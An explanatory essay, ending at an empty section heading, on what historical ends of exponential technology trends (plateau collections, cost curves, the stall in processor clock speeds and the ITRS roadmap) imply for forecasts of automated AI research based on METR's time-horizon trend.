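# What ended technology exponentials teach about forecasting automated AI progress

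## What does it mean for an exponential trend to end?

An exponential trend is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. A quantity that grows this way has a constant doubling time and forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis represent equal multiples. Several measures of technology followed such lines for decades and then departed from them, perhaps the best known being processor clock speed. Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research rely heavily on extending such lines. If a line bends before it reaches the milestone, the forecast will be off by years or wrong altogether.

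Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Partial automation already exists. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Anthropic places more than 90% of its work at or above the level "AI collaborates". The same paper reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Full automation has not arrived. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

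One milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, forecast its arrival by extrapolating "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. On those guesses, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. That date depends on the doubling time staying constant. A doubling time of ten months gives early 2030, and if uplift levels off at 10, it never reaches 20 and the method gives no date.

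Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier, putting the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. The biggest reason for the change was an outside estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but several supporting calculations again relied on extending trends.

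### Three kinds of growth

Write y for the quantity and dy/dt for its rate of change. Exponential growth follows the equation

dy/dt = ry

with r constant, so the increase is always the same fraction of what is already there. The doubling time is 0.693/r.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

While y is tiny beside K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When y reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and as y nears K, growth approaches zero, which makes the curve S-shaped. An epidemic roughly follows this curve because the virus eventually runs short of people to infect.

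Hyperbolic growth bends the other way:

dy/dt = ky^(1+a), with a above 0

Here the percentage growth rate is ky^a, which rises as y grows. Each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and y reaches infinity on a definite date.

In the table, all three start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of one doubling a year, because r and k are both 0.693 per year. The logistic ceiling is 1,000 and a is 0.1.

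| Years | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 70 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 3,250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 135,000 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 55 million |

After two years the curves differ by about a tenth, so they are hard to tell apart early. After twelve years they predict very different outcomes, and the hyperbola reaches infinity less than two and a half years later.

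A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Researchers expect the equation to stop matching reality at some earlier point. A hyperbola can still be the best description of a process over many orders of magnitude before that. Ord adds that it will probably fail at an earlier date than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. Some curves grow faster than an exponential yet stay finite at every date. Ord's example is dy/dt = y log y, which gives an exponential of an exponential.

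The logistic equation also shows that the maxim "all exponentials end" is of little use to a forecaster, because it is true wherever the ceiling is. In the example, raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million moves the halfway point from year ten to year twenty. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but argues that this need not happen at the moment someone analyses it. A useful forecast of an ending needs some estimate of the ceiling, K, or at least a reason to think that y is close to it.

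### Four kinds of ending

The word "end" covers at least four events. The most drastic is a stall, in which growth in the measure stops, or falls to a small fraction of its former rate, for years. If the exponential in the table stalled in year ten, it would still be near 1,024 in year fifteen, when the old trend would have reached 32,768.

In a slowdown, growth continues at a clearly lower rate. This can barely change a forecast for next year but make a long-range forecast badly wrong, because the delay grows with each doubling. If the doubling time lengthens from one year to two, a milestone one doubling away arrives a year late, and one ten doublings away arrives ten years late.

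Sometimes a technology reaches its limit and growth pauses until a successor technology (a new design or method) takes over. On a chart covering fifty years, the pause may be a small step in an otherwise straight line. While it is happening, however, it looks the same as a lasting stall. Forecasters cannot tell the two apart from the measured trend alone, and also need to know which successors are being developed in laboratories.

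Finally, a measure can stop mattering while the wider field advances, as often happens with AI benchmarks. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to flatten as models approach full marks, however fast the models are improving. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that individual benchmarks reach that point increasingly quickly. A stall in AI capabilities would delay automated AI research by years, but a used-up benchmark would at most make it harder to forecast.

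### The measure and the goal

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second. Buyers wanted useful computation, and for a long time raising clock speed was a good way to get it. But the trends in clock speed and useful computation are separate, and one can end without the other.

The time horizon has attracted more attention than any other measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed the measure. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called its trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's working time, though the name leads many people to think it means the AI's. On tasks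 it can do, the AI is usually several times faster than a person.

METR computes the horizon in stages. It begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from picking out a file of a certain type, which takes a person three seconds, to speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which takes eight hours, and a few are longer still. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times gives each task a length, t. For the remaining tasks METR relies on estimates. AI agents then try every task several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's record of successes and failures:

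p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the chance of success and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 (invented but plausible values) would succeed at 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour ones. This S-curve describes one model's success across tasks of different lengths, not logistic growth over time. The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's h against its release date and draw a straight line through the points.

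Kwa and colleagues did this for models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They extended the line and projected that the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Errors in the human timings affect the slope of METR's time horizon trend less than they affect the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since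 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A straight line in the time horizon also need not mean steady progress in anything else. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how human time converts into difficulty for an AI, and finds the relation nearly flat between two and thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

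METR's measure of AI progress is also nearing its limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The full title of the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If METR's trend line went flat now, the fourth kind of ending would be the first explanation to suspect.

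The measure can also rise faster than progress toward the goal. AI companies want finished research, but METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and can be scored automatically. METR likens its human timings to those of a new hire with little context. On a set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

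Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a composite benchmark score rather than from METR's direct measurements of those models. But a large gap is believable because Kwa and colleagues also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

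A forecast depends heavily on whether the gap is constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the milestone by roughly three years at the original pace, or under two at the pace METR has measured since 2023, but leave the trend intact. A widening gap would mean that progress toward the goal follows a different trend. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on their messier and tidier tasks, which favours a constant gap. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, which favours a widening one. Four months at one company is thin evidence, but it comes from the kind of work the forecasts are about. Epoch AI, a research group, gives another reason not to infer progress toward the goal directly from the measure. It found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four capability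 measures, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer.

### Outputs and the inputs behind them

An exponential trend may continue because its inputs grow every year. The time horizon is an output, and one input behind it is effective compute, which is training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains on four times as much compute, with algorithms that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, and effective compute by a factor of more than ten.

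Treating algorithmic progress as a separate multiplier on compute is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to match the old one using C. For some innovations, f(C) grows with the size of the training run. The multiplier can then appear to rise each year simply because training runs are getting bigger, so part of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from increased spending.

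Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what this dependence could mean for METR's trend. Let the time horizon Y be some function of effective compute, Y = F(AC), where C is training compute and A the multiplier from algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which also take compute, E, and ideas may get harder to find as A rises:

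dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

(This β is unrelated to METR's.) When E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Both parts of effective compute then depend on how fast compute is growing. Since compute and the time horizon each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, their growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. When Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model's predicted date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. This is a slowdown in the sense used above, and it could happen without any technical limit if a company increased its budget more slowly.

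The evidence for the proportional relationship is decent but limited. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, with some levelling off at the top. More importantly, Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and research labour does not. If labour also matters, and AI supplies more and more of it, better algorithms add to the supply of researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. Ord shows that this loop can turn an equation with diminishing returns into the hyperbolic one, even with compute held fixed.

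## How often do technology trends stop, and for how long?

The most direct count of stalled technology trends is *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), written primarily by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI partly through historical evidence. It covers eleven series of performance data, which contain 23 periods of progress averaging 20 years (range 5 to 78) and 18 plateaus averaging 21 years (range 5 to 53). At face value, a technology measure spends almost as much time on plateaus as it does improving.

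In the table, a plus sign marks a plateau that was still going when the data ended.

| Measure | Data | Plateaus (first year: length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940: 30+ |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955: 10 |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933: 5; 1943: 5; 1960: 10+ |
| Highest altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 1935: 16; 1970: 53+ |
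| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909: 12; 1939: 24; 1970: 27 |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963: 46 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988: 27 |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935: 5; 1960: 20 (both slowdowns) |
| Brightest artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943: 17; 1976: 19 |
| Fibre-optic bandwidth times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985: 5 |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937: 45 |

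The trend in light intensity stopped most abruptly. The record had not moved for 17 years when lasers arrived in 1960. Over the next 16 years, lasers raised it by ten orders of magnitude, doubling it roughly every six months, which is about as fast as METR's time horizon has been doubling. The record then did not move for 19 years. A trend can therefore double more than 30 times at that pace and still stop abruptly.

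AI Impacts lists several possible causes of plateaus but doesn't match them to particular ones. A technology may reach a physical limit, such as the Carnot efficiency, the theoretical maximum for an engine that turns heat into work. The system in which people use it may have no room for a larger version. Cheaper fuel reduces the incentive to build more efficient tractors, regulation can hinder progress, and a war can move researchers onto other problems. Several of the plateaus cover the Second World War.

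The remaining cause on the list comes from Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* also supplied the tractor, locomotive and power plant data. A "technological guidepost", a term Sahal returned to in *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985), is a basic design with a few essential features that stay fixed while engineers make many small improvements. Progress stops when they have found the best version of the design and restarts when somebody introduces a different one. The laser fits this pattern well. If Sahal is right, the length of a plateau depends mostly on how long a successor technology takes to arrive, and the old design's record is little help in predicting that.

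### Problems with the plateau data

AI Impacts looked for visible changes in each series and did no statistical analysis, so the dates depend on judgement. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, are an example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* describes a slow rise from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to just under 30 in 1986, when theory apparently put the limit at around 30. New ceramic materials then reached 93 kelvin in 1987 and more than 130 by 1993. The collection dates the plateau from 1988, which makes it 27 years long, but dating it from the 1993 record would make it 22.

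The plateau's length also depends on what counts as a record. The material that ended the plateau in 2015 needed enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the old record held for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) broke it by reaching 151 kelvin, as they report in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They squeezed a ceramic and then released the pressure very quickly.

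A more serious problem is that the series were selected in ways that favor pauses. Eight of the eleven come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which examined 38 trends to find sudden leaps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started from around ninety suggested cases of possibly abrupt technological change. They deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps, and a measure that advances in rare leaps will usually stand still between them. Heninger's page is also a list of examples of stopping, so a trend without a plateau had little reason to appear on it. The list is also incomplete, since it omits airspeed records. We can therefore learn almost nothing about what share of technology trends pause or slow from the fact that all eleven of these did.

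The durations of plateaus are more useful than their frequency, but they need correcting too. Three plateaus were still going when the data ended, so their true lengths are unknown and the average of 21 years is too low. If a plateau is equally likely to end in any year, the standard estimate of the average length is the total time spent on plateaus divided by the number that ended, which is 376 years divided by 15, or about 25 years. The lengths also vary widely. Four of the 18 plateaus lasted only five years, and three lasted 45 or more.

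Most of the series also track records, and a record is broken only when somebody pays for an attempt. The Apollo programme set the altitude record in 1970, and nobody funded a trip farther from Earth in the following 53 years, so that plateau reflects budgets more than rocket technology. The plateau in structure height runs from a television mast in 1963 to the Burj Khalifa in 2009, but Taipei 101 raised the record for buildings alone in 2004. Neither case looks much like a technology that companies improve every year because customers will pay for it.

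### Costs fall more steadily

There is better evidence for products of that kind. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled data on the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual figures for each. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means they fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

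The most accurate formula was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because they give the same curve when production grows exponentially, as Sahal explained in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

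When production stops growing exponentially, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that the fall will slow. Nagy and colleagues could not determine which is right, because their database had too few technologies whose production had slowed. The question matters for AI because Whitfill and colleagues' model ties progress to the growth of compute in much the same way as Wright's law ties it to production.

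Forecast errors in this study were larger for years further ahead. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year. Based on data up to 2009, the method's forecast for home solar electricity was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the growth of these errors on a firmer footing. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

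y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by a constant amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock n. A shock is never undone. If a bad year leaves costs 20% above the old line, the best forecast starts from the new level and continues at the old slope. When a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance of the shocks, is

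(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope, and it dominates at long range. With m = 5, the expression is 2.4 at one year and 60 at ten years, so the typical error, which is the square root of the expression, is five times as large at ten years as at one.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, using 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for these runs gave a good match. They also found that faster trends are noisier. On their fitted line, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year has typical yearly shocks of about 0.06, and one whose log cost falls by 0.5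 a year has shocks of 0.4. Measured in years of progress, though, the faster technology is slightly more predictable, because a typical shock equals 0.8 years of its progress, compared with 1.2 years for the slower one.

The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and since 1980 it had been falling by around 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond expected this to continue, but estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The same calculation gives about 8% for a ten-year horizon. A technology as noisy as solar could therefore plausibly go a decade without net progress by chance.

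The model is much too confident about a steadier technology such as transistors. Transistor costs fell by 0.5 a year on the log scale with relatively small shocks, so the formula puts the chance of a ten-year standstill below one in 10,000. The model is overconfident because it draws future shocks from the same distribution as past ones, and it includes no limit on progress and no way for a design to run out of improvements. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that they did not explicitly model structural breaks (lasting changes of trend), but they argue that the hindcasts include several such breaks and the errors still came out about as predicted. That is a fair defence of the method's average accuracy across many technologies, but a poor reason to trust a tiny probability for any single one.

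Farmer and Lafond's sample also leans towards trends that kept going. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting in the past would not have known which technologies to leave out. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972 and stop that year, so they cannot show any later stall. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, actual progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, as one would expect if some trends were slowing, although there are few data at that range.

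### Steps and waits

Marketing researchers have studied a third kind of measure, the performance of the best product on sale. Sood and Tellis argue that it improves in irregular steps, with long flat periods followed by spurts, rather than along a single S-curve. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then improved enough to retake it. Anyone who fitted an S-curve during the flat years would have concluded that the technology was mature.

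Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a model that forecasts technological progress as a series of steps and waits. A step is any improvement in the best commercial product, however small, and a wait is the time until the next step. They tested the model on 804 technology-years of data from 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. It estimates the size of a technology's steps and the length of its waits from that technology's own history and the histories of the others.

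Average waits ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs. The median was 4.5 years, and only four of the 25 technologies averaged more than ten. These pauses are short compared with AI Impacts' plateaus, and most would barely be visible on a chart covering a century.

Sood and colleagues then had several models predict each technology's final five years of data. Without any extra information about the technologies, the step-and-wait model had a median error of 0.20, against 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.45 for an exponential. Assuming no improvement at all gave an error of 0.24, so over five years it was more accurate than extending the exponential. However, all the forecasts covered much the same recent years, which included a global recession, and the differences might be smaller in another period.

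### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement between the cost studies and the plateau collection comes from what they measure. The unit cost of a mass product reflects thousands of small changes in design, materials, factories and supply chains. If one source of savings ends, others usually continue, so the total stays fairly smooth. A performance record depends on a single best example, so it stays the same until somebody beats it. Cost and performance can also change separately in the same product. A lamp that gets cheaper every year without becoming more efficient is improving by Nagy and colleagues' measure but not by Sood and colleagues', which excludes cost.

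The length of the data also matters. AI Impacts' periods of progress last 20 years on average, and many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 points, so a series can easily fall within one period of progress. Most of AI Impacts' series run for 50 years or more, which gives a trend far more time to stop.

METR's time horizon is closest to the measure that Sood and colleagues used, because it tracks the performance of the best AI models regardless of cost. Companies compete hard to improve that performance, so a 45-year wait like the one for bridges is a poor comparison. But smooth cost curves are less reassuring than they seem, since the time horizon doesn't measure cost. The price of a fixed level of AI performance is a unit cost, and it could keep falling for years after the best models stopped improving.

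## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising, and did the industry foresee it?

Transistors have one of the steadiest cost trends in Farmer and Lafond's data, yet the clock speeds of the processors that contain them stalled in the mid-2000s. Clock frequency had historically doubled every two years, or grown by about 41% a year, according to *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the industry roadmap's design group. At the end of 2004, Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 GHz (3.8 billion cycles per second). In 2024 its fastest reached 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts. That is growth of about 2.5% a year. At the old rate, clock speed would have reached about 3,900 GHz by the end of 2024.

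### Dennard scaling

For decades, chipmakers could make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in a 1974 paper, and engineers now call the effect Dennard scaling. A transistor is a switch, and each time it switches it charges or discharges a small capacitance, C, at the supply voltage, V. If it does so f times a second, it uses power of roughly

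P = CV²f

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of its insulating layers. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by k²/k, which is k. They also lower the voltage by k, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same. The smaller transistor switches k times as fast, so the clock frequency can rise by k. Power per transistor becomes

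(C/k)(V/k)²(kf) = CV²f/k²

Each transistor now takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. Each also uses 1/k² of its former power, so power per unit of area stays constant. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so power per unit of area determines how much cooling the chip needs.

Each generation of chip manufacturing typically had a scaling factor k of about 1.4. *Scaling*, a set of university lecture slides, describes features shrinking by 30% every two to three years and notes that shrinking dimensions by a factor of √2 halves the area.

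If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, power per transistor is (C/k)V²(kf) = CV²f, so it no longer falls. Each unit of area still holds k² times as many transistors, so power per area rises by k².

| Change per generation, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.51 | × 1 |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
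| Power per transistor | × 0.51 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 1.96 |

If voltage stays fixed and clock speeds keep rising, three generations multiply the heat from each square centimetre by 7.5. Even at a constant clock speed, power per area rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation. If every transistor kept switching in the same share of clock cycles, designers would have to cut the frequency by a factor of 1.4 each generation to keep power per area constant. In practice, they found it easier to use many of the extra transistors for memory, where few switch in any given cycle.

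### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who lower the supply voltage have to lower the threshold too or accept a slower transistor. But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off. The current that leaks through it follows

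I ∝ 10^(−Vt/S)

where Vt is the threshold voltage. At room temperature, S cannot go below about 0.06 volts in a conventional transistor, because it depends on the thermal energy of the electrons. Making the transistor smaller does not reduce it. With S at 0.06, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.18 volts multiplies the leakage by 100, and this current flows whether or not the transistor is doing anything.

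Dennard and colleagues knew this, and in their 1974 paper they named behaviour below the threshold as an area in which the devices fail to scale. The problem mattered little while thresholds were high, but by 2001 it was clear in the industry's own plans. In the device figures on Kahng's slides, the threshold of high-performance transistors was to fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007, while leakage rose a hundredfold. By 2016 the threshold was to be 0.003 volts and leakage a thousand times its 2001 level.

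Variation between chips made leakage harder to manage. In a talk on processor design, Naffziger (2006) showed chips whose maximum speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 and whose leakage differed by a factor of more than three. A designer could raise the voltage to help slow circuits reach the intended frequency, but power rises with the square of the voltage.

Current also leaked through the gate's insulating layer, which had become only a few atoms thick. Engineers solved much of that problem by replacing the insulator. They began work on new materials in the mid-1990s, and Intel sold its first chips with them in 2007. The new insulator allowed transistors to keep shrinking, but it did not change the 0.06-volt limit.

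### The 1990s used up the cooling

Dennard scaling allows clock speed to rise by a factor of 1.4 per generation, but in the 1990s it doubled each generation. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) attributes a factor of about 1.4 to faster transistors and another 1.4 to doing less work in each clock cycle.

The second method, pipelining, is like dividing an assembly line into more, shorter stations. The clock can tick faster because each stage has less to do, although each instruction must pass through more stages. The ITRS measured cycle length in units of the delay through one inverter, the simplest logic gate. A cycle lasted 32 such delays in the 180-nanometre generation and 26 in the next, at 130 nanometres. The practical minimum was 14 to 16, because some operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers, must fit into one cycle. Even without that constraint, circuits could not generate a clean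 clock pulse below six to eight delays. After the 130-nanometre generation, further pipelining could therefore raise clock speeds by less than a factor of two. This limit was unusually well defined, and engineers could work it out in advance.

The voltage was also falling more slowly than Dennard's rule required, to 0.85 times its previous value each generation instead of 0.7. At these historical rates, the power formula gives 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1, so power per transistor stayed about the same. With twice as many transistors in the same area, heat per unit of area roughly doubled every generation during the years when clock speeds rose fastest.

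The end of Dennard scaling therefore only partly explains why clock speeds stopped rising. The industry had been exceeding Dennard's rule for years, which was possible only because its chips had started out cool. The first Pentium of 1993 used about 15 watts, and the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 of 2004 used up to 115, by which point little cheap cooling was left.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to that generation of Pentium 4, along with a related server chip called Jayhawk. In October it dropped a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already announced. It switched to processors with two cores (separate processing units on one chip), and its Core 2 line of 2006 ran below 3 GHz but did more work per cycle. Clock speeds rose slowly after that, and IBM sold mainframe processors at 5.5 GHz in 2012, but those went into expensive machines with elaborate cooling.

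### What the roadmap projected

The industry published its expectations in unusual detail in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which covered the next 15 years and had a new edition every odd-numbered year. ITRS (2001) drew on 839 volunteer experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Each edition had a table of clock frequencies for the fastest circuits on a chip, shown here in GHz.

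| Year | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | – | – | 73.1 | 12.4 |

The 2001 figures include a slowdown in clock speed growth, from the historical 41% a year to about 24% until 2010 and 16% after that. The design group had seen that the gains from pipelining were running out, and one of Kahng's slides states that there would be "no more doubling of clock frequency at each node" (manufacturing generation). That forecast was right, but it was a mistake to assume that clock speeds would still rise as fast as transistors improved.

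Kahng's slides also show a much slower path, from the roadmap's 2000 update, that assumes no innovation in chip design. Clock speed starts at 0.6 GHz in 1999, doubles every four years until 2005, and then doubles every six years. This gives 1.7 GHz for 2005, less than half the true figure, and 3.4 GHz for 2011, close to the standard speed of fast desktop processors that year. The agreement is partly luck, since real chips passed 3.4 GHz in 2004 and then stayed near it. Still, the ITRS had a path available with a low enough long-run figure and did not adopt it.

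ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2003) instead raised the projection for 2007 by 38%, from 6.7 to 9.3 GHz. Most of the increase probably came from a revised assumption about pipelining. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), which accompanied the same clock figures, put the shortest practical clock cycle at 12 inverter delays, down from 16 in 2001. That change alone would raise frequency by a third.

The 2003 edition also abandoned the steep fall in voltage. In 2001 the ITRS had expected high-performance chips to run at 0.7 volts in 2007, and now it expected 1.1. If capacitance and the amount of switching stayed the same, the two changes together would multiply power by

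(1.1/0.7)² × (9.3/6.7) ≈ 3.4

Yet the maximum power allowed for such a chip in 2007 barely changed, from 190 watts to 189, and the planned chip size stayed the same. A design with more memory and less switching could have closed some of the 3.4-fold gap, but closing all of it would have been hard. Anyone who combined the published tables in 2003 had good reason to doubt the clock figures.

ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), published after Intel's cancellations, repeated the 2003 edition's clock figures for every year the two editions share and extended them at about 17% a year, reaching 73 GHz in 2020. It listed 5.2 GHz for 2005, when the fastest desktop processor on sale ran at 3.8 GHz. The industry was still ambitious. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that in a speech that July, Bob Doering of Texas Instruments called the new roadmap proposal "significantly more aggressive"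 than earlier ones on several measures of shrinking, while acknowledging growing difficulties.

ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) corrected the forecast. It started from 4.7 GHz, the speed of a server processor that IBM released that year, and cut projected growth to about 8% a year. This lowered the projection for 2020 from 73 GHz to 12 GHz. Transistors would still get about 17% faster each year, but according to a footnote, the design group lowered the clock trend to reflect the recent slowing and an affordable limit of 200 watts per chip. EE Journal's *The Road Ahead* (2009) called the 2007 edition "a weighty update" and said the whole roadmap seemed to have been thoroughly cleaned up.

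The 2011 edition lowered projected growth again, to about 4% a year, although it also changed how it measured frequency. Even the 2007 projection for 2020 was more than double the 5.3 GHz that the fastest desktop processor reached in bursts that year. Each correction came after growth had already slowed, and each still projected somewhat faster growth than followed.

### Power was already in the roadmap

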